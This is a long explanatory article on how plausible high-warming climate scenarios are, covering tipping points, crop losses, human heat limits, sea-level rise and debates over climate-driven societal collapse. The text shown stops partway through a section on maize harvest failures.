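Much of the public's picture of a ruined future comes from one emissions scenario, RCP8.5, which researchers published in 2011 as the highest of four pathways for climate models to use. The number refers to the extra heat trapped by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its designers assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow technical progress, no climate policy and several times as much coal burning as today. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, has similar emissions but in a richer world that grows rapidly on fossil fuels. Both lead to between 4.6 and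 4.9°C of warming by 2100.

The designers meant RCP8.5 to represent the high end of what could happen, but many later studies called it "business as usual". Roger Pielke Jr. and the energy researcher Justin Ritchie counted more than 8,500 papers that used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 between the start of 2020 and the middle of 2021. Scientists had a legitimate reason to use it, because strong warming stands out from natural variation in the weather, which makes its effects easier to measure in a model. But when newspapers reported those effects, they often left out the scenario and presented the results as what scientists expect.

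In April 2026 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who design the scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment, dropped SSP5-8.5. They wrote that emissions this high "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent path of emissions. Their new high scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies, but annual carbon dioxide emissions still reach only 55 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. Hausfather points out that this is the first time in four generations of climate modelling that the top of the range has come down.

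Hausfather and the Norwegian climate researcher Glen Peters accepted much of Pielke's long-standing criticism in 2020, when they wrote in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting RCP8.5 as business as usual. They still thought it useful for exploring extreme risks. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues at the Woods Hole research centre in Massachusetts defended it more strongly that year, arguing that cumulative emissions had so far followed RCP8.5 closely. This was true, but all of the scenarios are close together in their early years and separate later, so a good match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100.

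The remaining disagreement is over how much of the fall in projected warming came from real progress. SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than the path of current policies, and Hausfather estimates that progress accounts for around 0.7°C of this gap. The other degree was never likely, which supports Pielke's complaint about how researchers used the scenario. It doesn't support the further claim that climate science has overestimated how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, because the designers revised an assumption about coal while estimates of climate sensitivity stayed the same.

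Studies that used RCP8.5 are still partly useful if readers look at the temperature and ignore the date. A model run that reaches 3°C in the 2060s can give a fair idea of heatwaves and rainfall at 3°C, even if the world gets there half a century later or never. This doesn't work for slow processes such as ice sheet melt, which depend on how long the warmth lasts. It also doesn't work for forecasts of deaths and economic damage, because people in 2110 may be richer and better protected than people in 2060.

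People in 2100 may be poorer than researchers used to assume. The new scenarios use updated projections. The middle path now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before, and income per person is 10 to 25% lower in most scenarios. The new high scenario is set in a world of rival blocs that struggle to adapt, whereas SSP5-8.5 was set in a wealthy world. Since vulnerability matters as much as heat, 3.3°C of warming in a poor and divided world could conceivably do as much harm as a higher temperature in a rich one.

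Van Vuuren and colleagues also retired the mildest old scenario, so the plausible range no longer includes the best outcomes or the worst. That scenario assumed that emissions would begin to fall steeply in 2020, which did not happen. In its replacement, warming peaks at about 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then drops back towards 1.5°C. UNEP now uses a similar path as its benchmark. That path requires cutting emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15%. It also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, mostly with methods that hardly exist yet at that scale.

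### The chance of something worse

Kemp and colleagues call 3°C of warming extreme. Hausfather's numbers for the medium scenario put the chance of passing that level by 2100 at a little under half. UNEP's odds imply a chance of about one in four, assuming the same bell curve as before.

The odds of reaching 4°C by 2100 are far lower, at about 3% in the medium scenario, according to Hausfather. They rise to 25% by 2150 and eventually to about 50% if emissions continue. In the high scenario, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 is around 60%, and about one in five model runs passes 5°C by that date.

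The projected timing of warming also counts against some of the gloomier predictions. Roger Hallam's four billion deaths by mid-century would supposedly result from 3°C of warming, but the medium scenario reaches 3°C around 2110 and the high scenario in the 2080s. Spratt puts 2°C at 2040, about a decade earlier than the medium scenario does.

All of these odds depend on policy, which nobody can forecast that far ahead. Hausfather thinks governments will probably keep strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades, which would make 4°C even less likely. But they could also weaken them, as the United States has under President Trump.

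The best argument that the odds are too low is that warming appears to have sped up. The planet warmed by about 0.2°C per decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The statistician Grant Foster and the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record, and found that the rate has been nearer 0.35°C per decade since about 2015. Other estimates of human-caused warming are lower, at around 0.27°C per decade, but also show an increase.

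Cleaner air explains at least part of the faster warming. China has cut its sulphur pollution steeply, and since 2020 international rules have forced ships to burn cleaner fuel, so fewer particles reflect sunlight back into space. If this is the whole explanation, the extra warming is what the particles had been masking, and the pace should slow once the air is clean. James Hansen, the former NASA scientist who warned the US Congress about global warming in 1988, argues that these particles had been hiding more warming than the IPCC assumes. That would mean greenhouse gases also cause more warming than the IPCC assumes, and he puts climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C. Low clouds have also thinned, and researchers can't yet tell how much of this comes from cleaner air and how much from the warming itself. If warming caused most of the thinning, Hansen is more likely to be right.

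Most climate scientists think Hansen's sensitivity estimate of 4.5°C is too high, partly because it is hard to reconcile with evidence from past climates. But it is within the range that Hausfather used. If Hansen is right, present policies would lead to between 3 and 4°C of warming, in the upper part of the existing range.

### Tipping points

Projections like this treat warming as fairly smooth, and simple climate models like Hausfather's do not simulate abrupt changes. Doomers therefore often base their case on tipping points. David Armstrong McKay led the standard review of these thresholds, published in *Science* in 2022. The table gives the review's best estimates of the thresholds, with the plausible range in brackets.

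| Part of the climate system | Threshold | Time to play out | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | About 7 metres of sea-level rise |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | About 3 metres of sea-level rise |
| Permafrost, abrupt local thaw | 1.5°C (1–2.3) | 200 years (100–300) | More carbon dioxide and methane |
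| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) | Forest loss, and 0.1–0.2°C of extra warming |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) | Severe cooling around the North Atlantic |
| Permafrost, widespread collapse | 4°C (3–6) | 50 years (10–300) | 0.2–0.4°C of extra warming |

At 2 to 3°C of warming, the world would probably cross the first three thresholds and might cross the others. The ranges are wide because the evidence comes from models, ancient climates and expert judgement.

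The ice sheets are the most likely to tip, but they would also change the most slowly. As Greenland's surface melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, where warm water can melt it from below. The process would be extremely hard to stop, and rising seas would eventually change coastlines around the world. But most of the rise would come over centuries or millennia, which gives people time to move, at enormous cost. Because the ice responds slowly, a brief overshoot of the temperature threshold might not tip it, so the length of an overshoot matters as well as its height.

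**The Amazon** makes much of its own rain. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and the wind carries it farther west, where it falls again. When enough trees die, rainfall declines and more trees die. Logging and burning disrupt the same cycle, but the 3.5°C threshold in the table doesn't account for them. Climate Action Tracker considers 1.5°C of warming, combined with deforestation, enough to cause widespread forest loss. The Amazon is therefore more fragile than the table suggests, but part of the outcome depends on the government of Brazil, where deforestation has recently dropped sharply.

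Permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, holds roughly twice as much carbon as the air. As it thaws, microbes break down old plant matter and release carbon dioxide and methane. Most of this happens gradually over decades and centuries, and much of the carbon would stay in the ground even in a much warmer world. The emissions are therefore more like those of an extra high-emitting country than the sudden release implied by the term "bomb", which people use because permafrost holds so much carbon.

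**The Atlantic overturning circulation** (AMOC) is the most serious of these risks for people alive this century. It carries warm surface water north, where the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice add fresh water, which is lighter and sinks less easily. If the sinking weakens enough, the current carries less salt north, which makes the water there even lighter.

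Scientists disagree about how close the circulation is to collapse. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100, though it expected it to weaken. Two years later the Danish researchers Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from sea-surface temperatures that a collapse could come around the middle of this century. Critics replied that these temperatures don't reliably show how the current is changing. Jonathan Baker of the UK's Met Office and colleagues found in 2025 that a weakened circulation survived even extreme warming in 34 climate models, because winds around Antarctica kept pulling deep water to the surface. In the same year Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at the few model runs that continue well past 2100. The circulation shut down in 70% of the runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The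 sample is small, but it suggests that the main danger comes after 2100, and that decisions made before then may determine whether the circulation shuts down.

The consequences for farming would be severe. Paul Ritchie of the University of Exeter and colleagues calculated in 2020 that a collapse would make Britain colder and much drier, and would cut the share of its land suitable for crops from 32% to 7%. Irrigation could in principle save much of the farmland, but they judged it too expensive. Tropical rain belts would shift south, disrupting the monsoons that hundreds of millions of farmers in West Africa and India depend on. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has estimated that a collapse on top of 2.5°C of warming would remove about half of the world's suitable land for wheat and for maize. Farmers could change crops and move production, and would probably have decades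 to do so. Even so, of the physical changes that could plausibly follow from 2 to 3°C of warming, this is the one that could most clearly cause a global food crisis.

### Why warming is unlikely to run away

Feedbacks amplify warming, but normally only up to a limit, contrary to the common fear that tipping points will set each other off until the planet heats itself beyond anyone's control. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. Warmer air then holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and there is less ice to reflect sunlight. If each degree of warming causes another 0.6°C, that 0.6°C causes a further 0.36°C, and so on. The series adds up to 2.5 times the original warming, which gives the commonly cited 3°C. Warming would grow without limit only if each degree caused at least one more. The planet is well short of this, because a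 hotter surface also sends more heat out to space.

The tipping points in the table would add little to total warming. None would add more than a few tenths of a degree, and losing the ice sheets would mainly raise sea levels. A collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation would lower the global average temperature by about half a degree, but it would do immense regional damage.

In 2018, Will Steffen, Johan Rockström and colleagues made the most influential case for a cascade. They suggested that warming of around 2°C might start a chain of feedbacks leading to a "Hothouse Earth" about 4 to 5°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate. They offered this as a possibility to investigate, and they expected the full change to take centuries or longer. They estimated that carbon feedbacks would add about half a degree to a 2°C world by 2100, part of which ordinary projections already include.

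Half a degree is still serious, since it could turn 2.7°C of warming into more than 3°C. But people could limit the warming by ending emissions, because temperatures should level off soon afterward, as Koven noted. The ice would keep melting for centuries, at a speed that depends on how warm the world was when emissions stopped.

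## What would 2 to 3 degrees do to food, health and coasts?

At 2 to 3°C of warming, farmers would harvest noticeably less than they otherwise would. Some very poor countries would have dangerous heat for weeks or months each year, and well over a hundred million people would live on land that only walls and pumps keep dry. Heat and hunger would probably kill millions over the century. But the estimated deaths from each harm, taken separately, are far below a tenth of humanity, and many of the largest published numbers are counts of people exposed to a danger, most of whom would survive it.

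### Food

Heat harms crops in several ways. Plants develop faster in warm weather, so their grain has less time to fill. A few very hot days around flowering can sterilise pollen. Hot air also draws more water out of soil and leaves. Plants that are short of water close their leaf pores, which saves moisture but shuts out the carbon dioxide they need to grow.

*New science of climate change impacts on agriculture* pools 1,010 published estimates and finds that higher temperatures alone reduce yields of the four most important food crops almost everywhere, especially in places that are already hot. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* gives median losses per degree of 7.1% for maize, 4.0% for soybeans, 3.7% for wheat and 2.3% for rice if farmers don't adapt. At those rates, the roughly 1.6°C of warming left before the world reaches 3°C would cut yields by about 11%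 for maize and 4% for rice. The simulations vary widely, though. For maize, a quarter show losses of more than 18% per degree, and another quarter show almost no loss or a gain.

Carbon dioxide itself offsets part of the damage. Wheat, rice and soybeans grow faster when the air contains more of it, and they lose less water because they can keep their pores partly closed. In open-air experiments, raising the concentration to about 550 parts per million has typically increased their yields by 10 to 20 percent. Maize already uses carbon dioxide more efficiently, so it gains little except in droughts. Grain grown at the higher concentration also contains less protein, iron and zinc, which matters most to people who eat little else.

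Researchers disagree more about how much of the loss farmers can recover by adapting. *Response of Wheat, Maize, and Rice to Changes in Temperature* estimates that yields are 64% higher with adaptation measures than without them, which would easily outweigh a loss of about 4% per degree. But better management would probably raise yields in today's climate too, so much of that gain may not come from coping with heat. Earlier studies often assumed that farmers adapt perfectly or not at all.

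In a study published in *Nature* in June 2025, Andrew Hultgren, Solomon Hsiang and more than a dozen other researchers tried to measure how farmers adapt in practice. They used records from more than 12,000 regions in 55 countries, covering six crops that supply two-thirds of humanity's calories. According to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*, each degree of warming reduces the world's capacity to produce food by 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of what people now consume. This estimate already accounts for farmers changing varieties, planting dates and fertiliser use. If emissions keep rising, these adjustments and higher incomes would offset about a third of the losses in 2100.

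The study's chart measures warming from the 2001–2010 average, which was almost 0.9°C above the late 19th century. Relative to that baseline, 2°C of total warming would reduce food production by about 130 calories per person per day and 3°C by about 250, or roughly 5% and 9% of present consumption. The loss could be larger, since the chart's caption gives a drop of nearly a quarter in the output of the six crops once warming passes 2°C above the 2001–2010 level, or close to 3°C in total. The study projects a loss of 11% in 2100 if emissions fall rapidly to net zero and 24% if they rise unchecked.

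Rice has an even chance of doing better in a warmer world because it benefits from warmer nights, but each of the other crops has a 70 to 90% chance of doing worse. The steepest losses are in rich farming regions such as the American Midwest, where yields fall by an average of 41% by 2100, compared with 28% in the poorest regions. Most climate damage, by contrast, hits the poor hardest. But Midwestern farmers can buy food, while poor families who depend on cassava may have nothing else to eat. Higher world prices also hurt people who already spend much of their income on food.

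Hultgren's results are based on adjustments that farmers have already made somewhere, so they can't show what new seeds might achieve. *Crop switching reduces agricultural losses from climate change in the United States* finds that growing different crops would halve American losses even under RCP8.5, although 5% of the country's cultivated land would no longer be worth farming. Farmers elsewhere could plough new land at the expense of forests and grassland, a risk that *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* examines.

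All of these losses are relative to what future harvests would be without the extra warming, and those harvests would probably be much bigger than today's. Average cereal yields have roughly tripled since 1961, from about 1.4 to more than 4 tonnes per hectare, and have lately grown by around 1% a year. American maize yields rose even as temperatures did, partly because farmers sowed earlier and planted varieties with a longer season, according to *Global crop yields can be lifted by timely adaptation of growing periods*. If yields kept growing by 1% a year, they would double by 2100, and a 24% loss would still leave them almost 60% above today's, while the population would be about 20% larger. But if growth slowed to 0.5% a year, the same loss would leave yields just 10% higher than now, and there would be less food per person unless farmers used more land.

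Hunger therefore depends heavily on technology and income as well as on the weather. The world grows enough food for everyone, yet more than 800 million people already go without food for a day or more at times. The IPCC's 2022 assessment cites projections that climate change will put between 8 and 80 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050, depending mainly on how poor and unequal the world is. That would mean many early deaths, particularly among small children. The projections suggest that a gradual fall in average yields would slow or reverse progress against hunger in some countries, rather than cause a worldwide famine.

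### Heat and the human body

A resting body constantly produces heat and has to get rid of it. Blood carries the heat to the skin, where some of it passes into the air if the air is cooler, and evaporating sweat removes the rest. Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, and *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* (Marino, 2026) points out that sweat that drips off the body barely cools it. If heat builds up faster than the body can shed it, the core temperature keeps rising from its normal 37°C. Physiologists call this uncompensable heat stress.

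Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, treat a core temperature of 43°C as the point of death from heat stroke, because 99.9% of people who exceed it die. Heat kills many others well before they reach that temperature, because their heart fails under the strain of pumping blood to the skin or their kidneys stop working.

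**Wet-bulb temperature** combines heat and humidity. It is the temperature a thermometer shows when wrapped in wet cloth, which is the lowest temperature evaporation can produce. It equals the air temperature when the air is saturated but is far lower when the air is dry. During the 2023 heatwave in Phoenix, Arizona, the air reached 46.7°C, but the wet-bulb temperature never rose above 24.3°C.

In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C as the limit of human survival. The skin has to stay at about 35°C or below to draw heat from a core at 37°C. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, even a body drenched in sweat can't shed heat, and they reasoned that six hours of it would be fatal. Their model suggested the world would have to warm by 5 to 7°C before such conditions occurred every year, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread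 exposure to noncompensable heat*. In later models, such conditions could occur occasionally around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at 3 to 4°C of warming.

The 35°C limit assumes a healthy, acclimatised person sitting naked in the shade, so most people would be in danger at lower wet-bulb temperatures. Researchers have put young, healthy volunteers in a chamber, given them very light activity and gradually made the air hotter or more humid. The volunteers' core temperatures began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C in humid air, and at a lower one in hot, dry air. Grist gives the range as 26 to 31°C.

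Researchers in Canada then checked whether this kind of test is reliable. Twelve volunteers came back for a nine-hour session at 42°C and 57% humidity, just above the limit the test had indicated for them. Their core temperatures never levelled off and many had to stop early, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. Those conditions equal a wet-bulb temperature of about 34°C, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the method than for any limit near 30°C.

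A person who crosses the limit has some hours to find somewhere cooler. Vanos and colleagues estimated the air temperature at which six hours in the shade would kill. At 50% humidity, it is 43.3°C for a young woman and 42.1°C for a woman over 65. At 10% humidity, it is 53.2°C for the younger woman but only 46.4°C for the older one, because older people sweat less.

Some recent heatwaves have already been this severe. Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the same physiological model to six of them, including those in Bangkok and Mecca in 2024 and in Larkana, Pakistan, in 2015. All six passed the deadly threshold for older people in direct sun, and five were associated with at least 1,000 deaths each, according to Australian National University's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026). Still, the great majority of older people in those places survived, because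 they didn't spend six hours in direct sun. A map of "unsurvivable" heat therefore shows where people will need shade, water and cooling, and shouldn't be read as a forecast that everyone there will die.

### Who would face this heat

*Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) applied the laboratory limits for young adults to climate projections. The table shows how many hours a year conditions would exceed those limits in six cities.

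| City | At 1.5°C | At 2°C | At 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen | 99 | 340 | 1,276 |
| Lahore, Pakistan | 70 | 147 | 447 |
| Dubai, United Arab Emirates | 32 | 118 | 384 |
| Delhi, India | 16 | 39 | 171 |
| Shanghai, China | 7 | 19 | 101 |
| Chicago, United States | 0.1 | 1 | 6 |

Average exposure per person worldwide rises from about 9 hours a year at 2°C to nearly 40 at 3°C, because the extra degree pushes densely populated parts of South Asia and China over the limit much more often.

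Qinqin Kong, Eran Bendavid and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with separate limits for young, middle-aged and older adults. At 3°C of warming, about two billion people would face at least 180 hours a year of heat that their bodies couldn't shed. Three-quarters of them would live in India, China, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Stanford University's *Study maps extreme heat risks for older adults* (2026) reports that older people face more of this heat at 1.5°C than young adults do at 4°C, so ageing populations will increase the danger even if the climate stops changing.

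Older people are the most vulnerable to heat, but children are more likely to live in hot countries. *Age-specific exposure to human-induced increases in humid heat* (Pietroiusti, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that warming already exposes the average child under ten to 28 extra days of heat stress a year, compared with 19 for people in their sixties. These are days when safety standards recommend less activity or regular rest, a much lower threshold than uncompensable heat.

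Oxford Martin School's *Global population living with extreme heat to double by 2050* (2026) puts 3.79 billion people in "extreme heat" at 2°C. That is nearly twice Stanford's count for 3°C, because the two teams use different definitions. Neither figure is an estimate of deaths. In Stanford's projection for 3°C, the entire population of Qatar is exposed, but almost everyone there has air conditioning. Over 80% of Pakistanis are also exposed, and many of them have no air conditioning or unreliable electricity.

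Heat also limits what people can do outdoors. Vanos and colleagues calculated the hardest activity a person can safely keep up, in units of the energy the body uses at rest. Housework takes about 3.3 units and digging takes 5. With moderate emissions, which lead to a little under 3°C, warming reduces a young adult's safe maximum on warm days by a median of 0.25 units by the end of the century. Old age reduces it by 1.3 to 2.9 units. Conditions that people can survive but in which they can't safely do anything except rest become significantly more common only with very high emissions, in parts of Arabia, northern India and Bangladesh, and even there they occur less than a tenth of the time. These results come from only two climate models, but they suggest that at 2 to 3°C the hottest inhabited regions would become harder to work in without becoming uninhabitable.

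### How many people would die from heat and disease

Heat now kills about 546,000 people a year, according to a Lancet Countdown estimate cited in the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Chilling prospects 2026 identifies countries at high risk for rising heat-related mortality*. Warming also prevents some deaths from cold, and so far cold deaths have fallen slightly more than heat deaths have risen, according to Our World in Data's *How many people die from extreme temperatures*. That balance shifts as temperatures rise, and the benefit goes mainly to cool, rich countries.

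Researchers project deaths by comparing daily temperatures with death records and applying the relationship to a warmer climate. This method includes deaths from heart and kidney failure as well as heat stroke, but it has to extrapolate to temperatures higher than any in the records. Climate Impact Lab (2026) projects that by 2050 changing temperatures will kill an extra 391,000 people a year in poorer countries and 39,000 in richer ones. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but the projected increase in the death rate is more than twice as large in Djibouti, which is much poorer.

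*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) projects 9 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 2.4°C and 83 million if it reaches 4.1°C. The toll grows so fast because each additional degree does more damage than the one before. The central estimate is around 100,000 deaths a year below 2°C and over four million a year at 4°C. The uncertainty is large, and in the low estimates warming saves lives overall.

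*Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* gives a bleaker estimate for moderate warming. Using records of 399 million deaths, it estimates that 4.5°C of warming would do harm equivalent to 85 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year by 2100, counting both deaths and the cost of protecting people. At 2.4°C the harm would be 84% smaller, which in a world of ten billion people is equivalent to about 1.4 million deaths a year, roughly as many as now die on the roads. These estimates assume that people keep getting richer and adapt as they have in the past. Without income growth or adaptation, the figure for 4.5°C would be 221 per 100,000.

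In 2014 the World Health Organization estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Heat would cause only 38,000 of these. Childhood undernutrition, malaria and diarrhoea would cause the rest, and these kill few people in countries with good food supplies, clean water and clinics.

### The human climate niche

Some of the largest numbers in this debate come from research on the "human climate niche". In 2020 Chi Xu and colleagues sorted the world's population by the average annual temperature and rainfall where people live. Population density peaks at about 13°C, with a smaller peak in hotter, monsoon regions. The researchers fitted a smooth curve with two humps to this pattern and found that the pattern had changed little over the past 6,000 years.

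In 2023, Timothy Lenton and colleagues used the curve to count people "outside the niche". They projected where people will live and how hot those places will be, then compared the result with the historical curve. If the curve would place 5% of humanity at a given temperature and the projection places 15% there, the extra 10% of humanity counts as outside the niche. Under a scenario leading to about 2.7°C of warming, roughly 40% of people, or 3.7 billion, would be outside the niche by 2100, according to *The world's largest cities under climate change and their adaptive capacity*.

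Holding warming to 1.5°C would still leave 2.7 billion people outside. So most of the 3.7 billion reflects warming that has nearly happened already and rapid population growth in hot countries. The extra 1.2°C adds about a billion.

Kemp and colleagues use a simpler measure, an average annual temperature above 29°C. Today about 30 million people live in such places, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With fairly high emissions and population growth, the number would reach about two billion by 2070. They list this among their reasons to fear a catastrophe, since societies have adapted to particular climates and might not be able to adjust to rapid warming.

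The obvious objection is that past settlement patterns don't show where people are able to live. People settled in mild places for many reasons, including fertile soil, navigable rivers and fewer tropical diseases, and for nearly all of those 6,000 years they had no way to cool a building. About two million people live in Mecca, where the average temperature is above 29°C. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* similarly argues that the 35°C wet-bulb limit can exaggerate the risk, because people use technology to live in harsh climates.

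The niche is still informative because crops, outdoor work and buildings are suited to the local climate, and many of the countries concerned can't afford to change them. But being outside the niche means living in a climate that relatively few people have lived in before. The research doesn't support treating the 3.7 billion as future refugees or deaths.

### Coasts

Seas rise because warm water expands and because glaciers and ice sheets melt. The IPCC's median projection for the rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, is about half a metre at 2°C of warming and 0.6 metres at 3°C. The gap is small because ice responds slowly. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* explains that researchers estimate the long-term rise separately for the same reason. Over 2,000 years, the IPCC expects seas to rise 2 to 6 metres if warming stays at 2°C and 4 to 10 metres if it stays at 3°C. Under very high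 emissions, rapid ice loss could raise seas by nearly 2 metres by 2100. The IPCC considers this outcome unlikely but can't rule it out.

In 2019 Scott Kulp and Benjamin Strauss of Climate Central combined sea-level projections with improved maps of coastal elevation. They found that 190 million people now live on land that will be below high tide in 2100 even with low emissions. With high emissions and unstable ice sheets, as many as 630 million live on land that would be below the level of an average yearly flood. These estimates ignore sea walls and dikes. The same maps show 110 million people living below high tide today, and barriers keep most of them dry.

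Jochen Hinkel and colleagues estimated in 2014 that if countries didn't improve their coastal defences, a sea-level rise of 25 to 123 centimetres would flood between 0.2 and 4.6% of the world's population every year by 2100. Building and maintaining dikes would cost $12 billion to $71 billion a year, far less than the damage they would prevent, so Hinkel and colleagues expected most countries to build them. That is a safe assumption for Shanghai or Rotterdam, but low-lying island states and poor, sinking river deltas may not be able to afford enough protection. Higher seas also make the flood worse if a dike breaks.

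The long-term rise in sea level is a much bigger problem. Strauss and colleagues calculated in 2021 that 4°C of warming would eventually put the high-tide line above land where as many as a billion people live, and that meeting the most ambitious Paris goals would roughly halve that number. Asia would be most affected. But the rise would take between 200 and 2,000 years, so nearly all of the people affected are not yet born, and most of them would have to move away or never settle there.

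### How these harms compare with a global catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues' lower threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity within years or decades, now a little over 800 million people. Bressler's central estimate for heat at 2.4°C is about 9 million deaths over 80 years, roughly a ninetieth of that. To kill 800 million people in 30 years, heat would have to cause about 27 million deaths a year, nearly 20 times the higher estimate of 1.4 million. Even Bressler's 83 million deaths at 4.1°C, warming that is unlikely this century under present policies, are a tenth of the threshold. A long power cut during an extreme heatwave could kill a great many people in one city or region, but not across the world at once.

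Rising seas could displace more people than any other harm from warming, but they would kill comparatively few of them, because most of the rise is slow enough for people to move away. But a single storm surge can drown many thousands of people where warnings and shelters are lacking.

Hunger is the harm that could come closest to killing a tenth of humanity. Amber Kerr's upper limit for deaths from hunger, in the low hundreds of millions, already allowed for bad politics. A slow 10 to 20% decline in yields should kill far fewer people, because farmers would have decades to respond and people could eat some of the crops now fed to animals, which are about a third of all crop calories. For the toll to reach a tenth of humanity, the world would have to lose several major harvests suddenly, and governments or markets would have to fail to get the remaining food to the people who needed it.

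## How could those harms bring down a society?

Pessimists generally argue that harms such as heat, hunger and rising seas could bring down a society by setting each other off, rather than alone, and that governments and markets can make things worse by the way they react. Researchers call such a chain a risk cascade. The early steps have happened before. Bad weather has pushed up food prices around the world, and high food prices have helped to bring down governments. The later steps, from fallen governments to global collapse, are much more speculative.

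### Why small shocks might spread

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to fear a global catastrophe. One is that changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies and in all five great mass extinctions. Another is that warming could directly trigger other disasters, such as war between states or the spread of a new disease.

Their third reason is systemic risk, the risk that separate failures spread until a whole system stops working. Economic damage, lost land and shortages of food and water might each be manageable, but together they would strain the same governments at once. For example, a cyclone could knock out a city's electricity just before a deadly heatwave. The model is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when losses on American mortgages spread through closely connected banks. Trade in food protects a country whose own harvest fails, but when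 many countries depend on a few big suppliers, it also spreads trouble from one supplier to all of them.

The last reason is latent risk, meaning damage that matters little until something else goes wrong. A world already struggling to grow enough food would find it harder to recover from a nuclear war.

Kemp and colleagues conclude that catastrophe could follow even "modest levels of warming". The outcome depends on how fragile societies are as well as on the temperature, so 2°C could harm a fragile world as much as 4°C would harm a sturdier one. This is a good reason not to treat any temperature as safe. But it also means that a sturdy world might withstand 3°C, and nobody can reliably measure how fragile the present one is.

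Steel and colleagues describe how a cascade of harms could reinforce itself. Failed harvests cause political conflict, which leaves a country less able to adapt, and its government may respond with export bans or war that spread the trouble to its neighbours. They accept that a change in climate has rarely brought down a society on its own. They take this to mean that a badly governed or divided society might collapse under a strain it could otherwise have survived, whereas optimists find it reassuring. They also concede that any account of local collapses spreading across the world is "inevitably somewhat speculative", because every case historians have studied was local.

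### Extreme heat over fragile states

To show where a cascade might start, Kemp and colleagues compared a map of the places expected to average above 29°C by around 2070 with the Fragile States Index, which scores countries by political instability. About two billion people are expected to live in those places by then. The hottest places and the most fragile states overlap strikingly, and the researchers warn of a possible "belt of instability". They also marked the capitals of nuclear-armed countries and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

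The map uses a scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2100 and the world warms by 2.8°C by about 2070. Hausfather's medium scenario, the closest to present policies, doesn't reach 2.8°C until the 2090s. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie criticised the paper for emphasising extreme scenarios. The map is still a fair guide to which places would be hottest, but people there would probably have two more decades to prepare.

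The fragility scores are a bigger problem, because they date from 2021. Kemp and colleagues call them "a necessarily rough proxy" and say the danger depends on fragile states failing to improve. A country's stability can change greatly in fifty years. In 1970 South Korea was poor and under authoritarian rule, while Venezuela was a democracy and one of the richest countries in Latin America. Anyone who had projected their stability forward to 2020 would have been wrong about both. But extreme heat may itself slow a country's development, so the hottest states won't necessarily become more stable.

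Ilan Kelman, who studies disasters at University College London, would emphasize a society's fragility rather than the heat. In his book *Disaster by Choice* (2020), he argues that natural hazards become disasters only when people are vulnerable, and that vulnerability comes largely from political choices. In early 2010, for example, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed 100,000 people or more in Haiti, by most estimates, while a far stronger one killed about 500 in Chile, where building standards were much better.

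Kelman also wrote to the journal that published *Climate Endgame*, urging researchers to draw on decades of earlier work and objecting to "uncritical" use of ideas such as tipping points. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed that the subject needs many disciplines and that judgements of risk depend on a society's values. But they replied that few earlier scholars had studied human extinction, and that a large literature supports the concept of tipping points.

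Kelman's view doesn't make collapse less likely, since bad government can kill people as easily as bad weather can. But if he is right, climate models can be only a small part of any forecast of collapse.

### A joint failure of the maize harvest

The best-studied trigger for a cascade is several big harvests failing in the same year. Farmers grow more maize than any other cereal. Kemp and colleagues report that the yearly chance of losses above 10% in the top four maize regions rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. These four countries supply 87% of the world's maize exports, a figure that Kemp and colleagues mistakenly give as their share of production.

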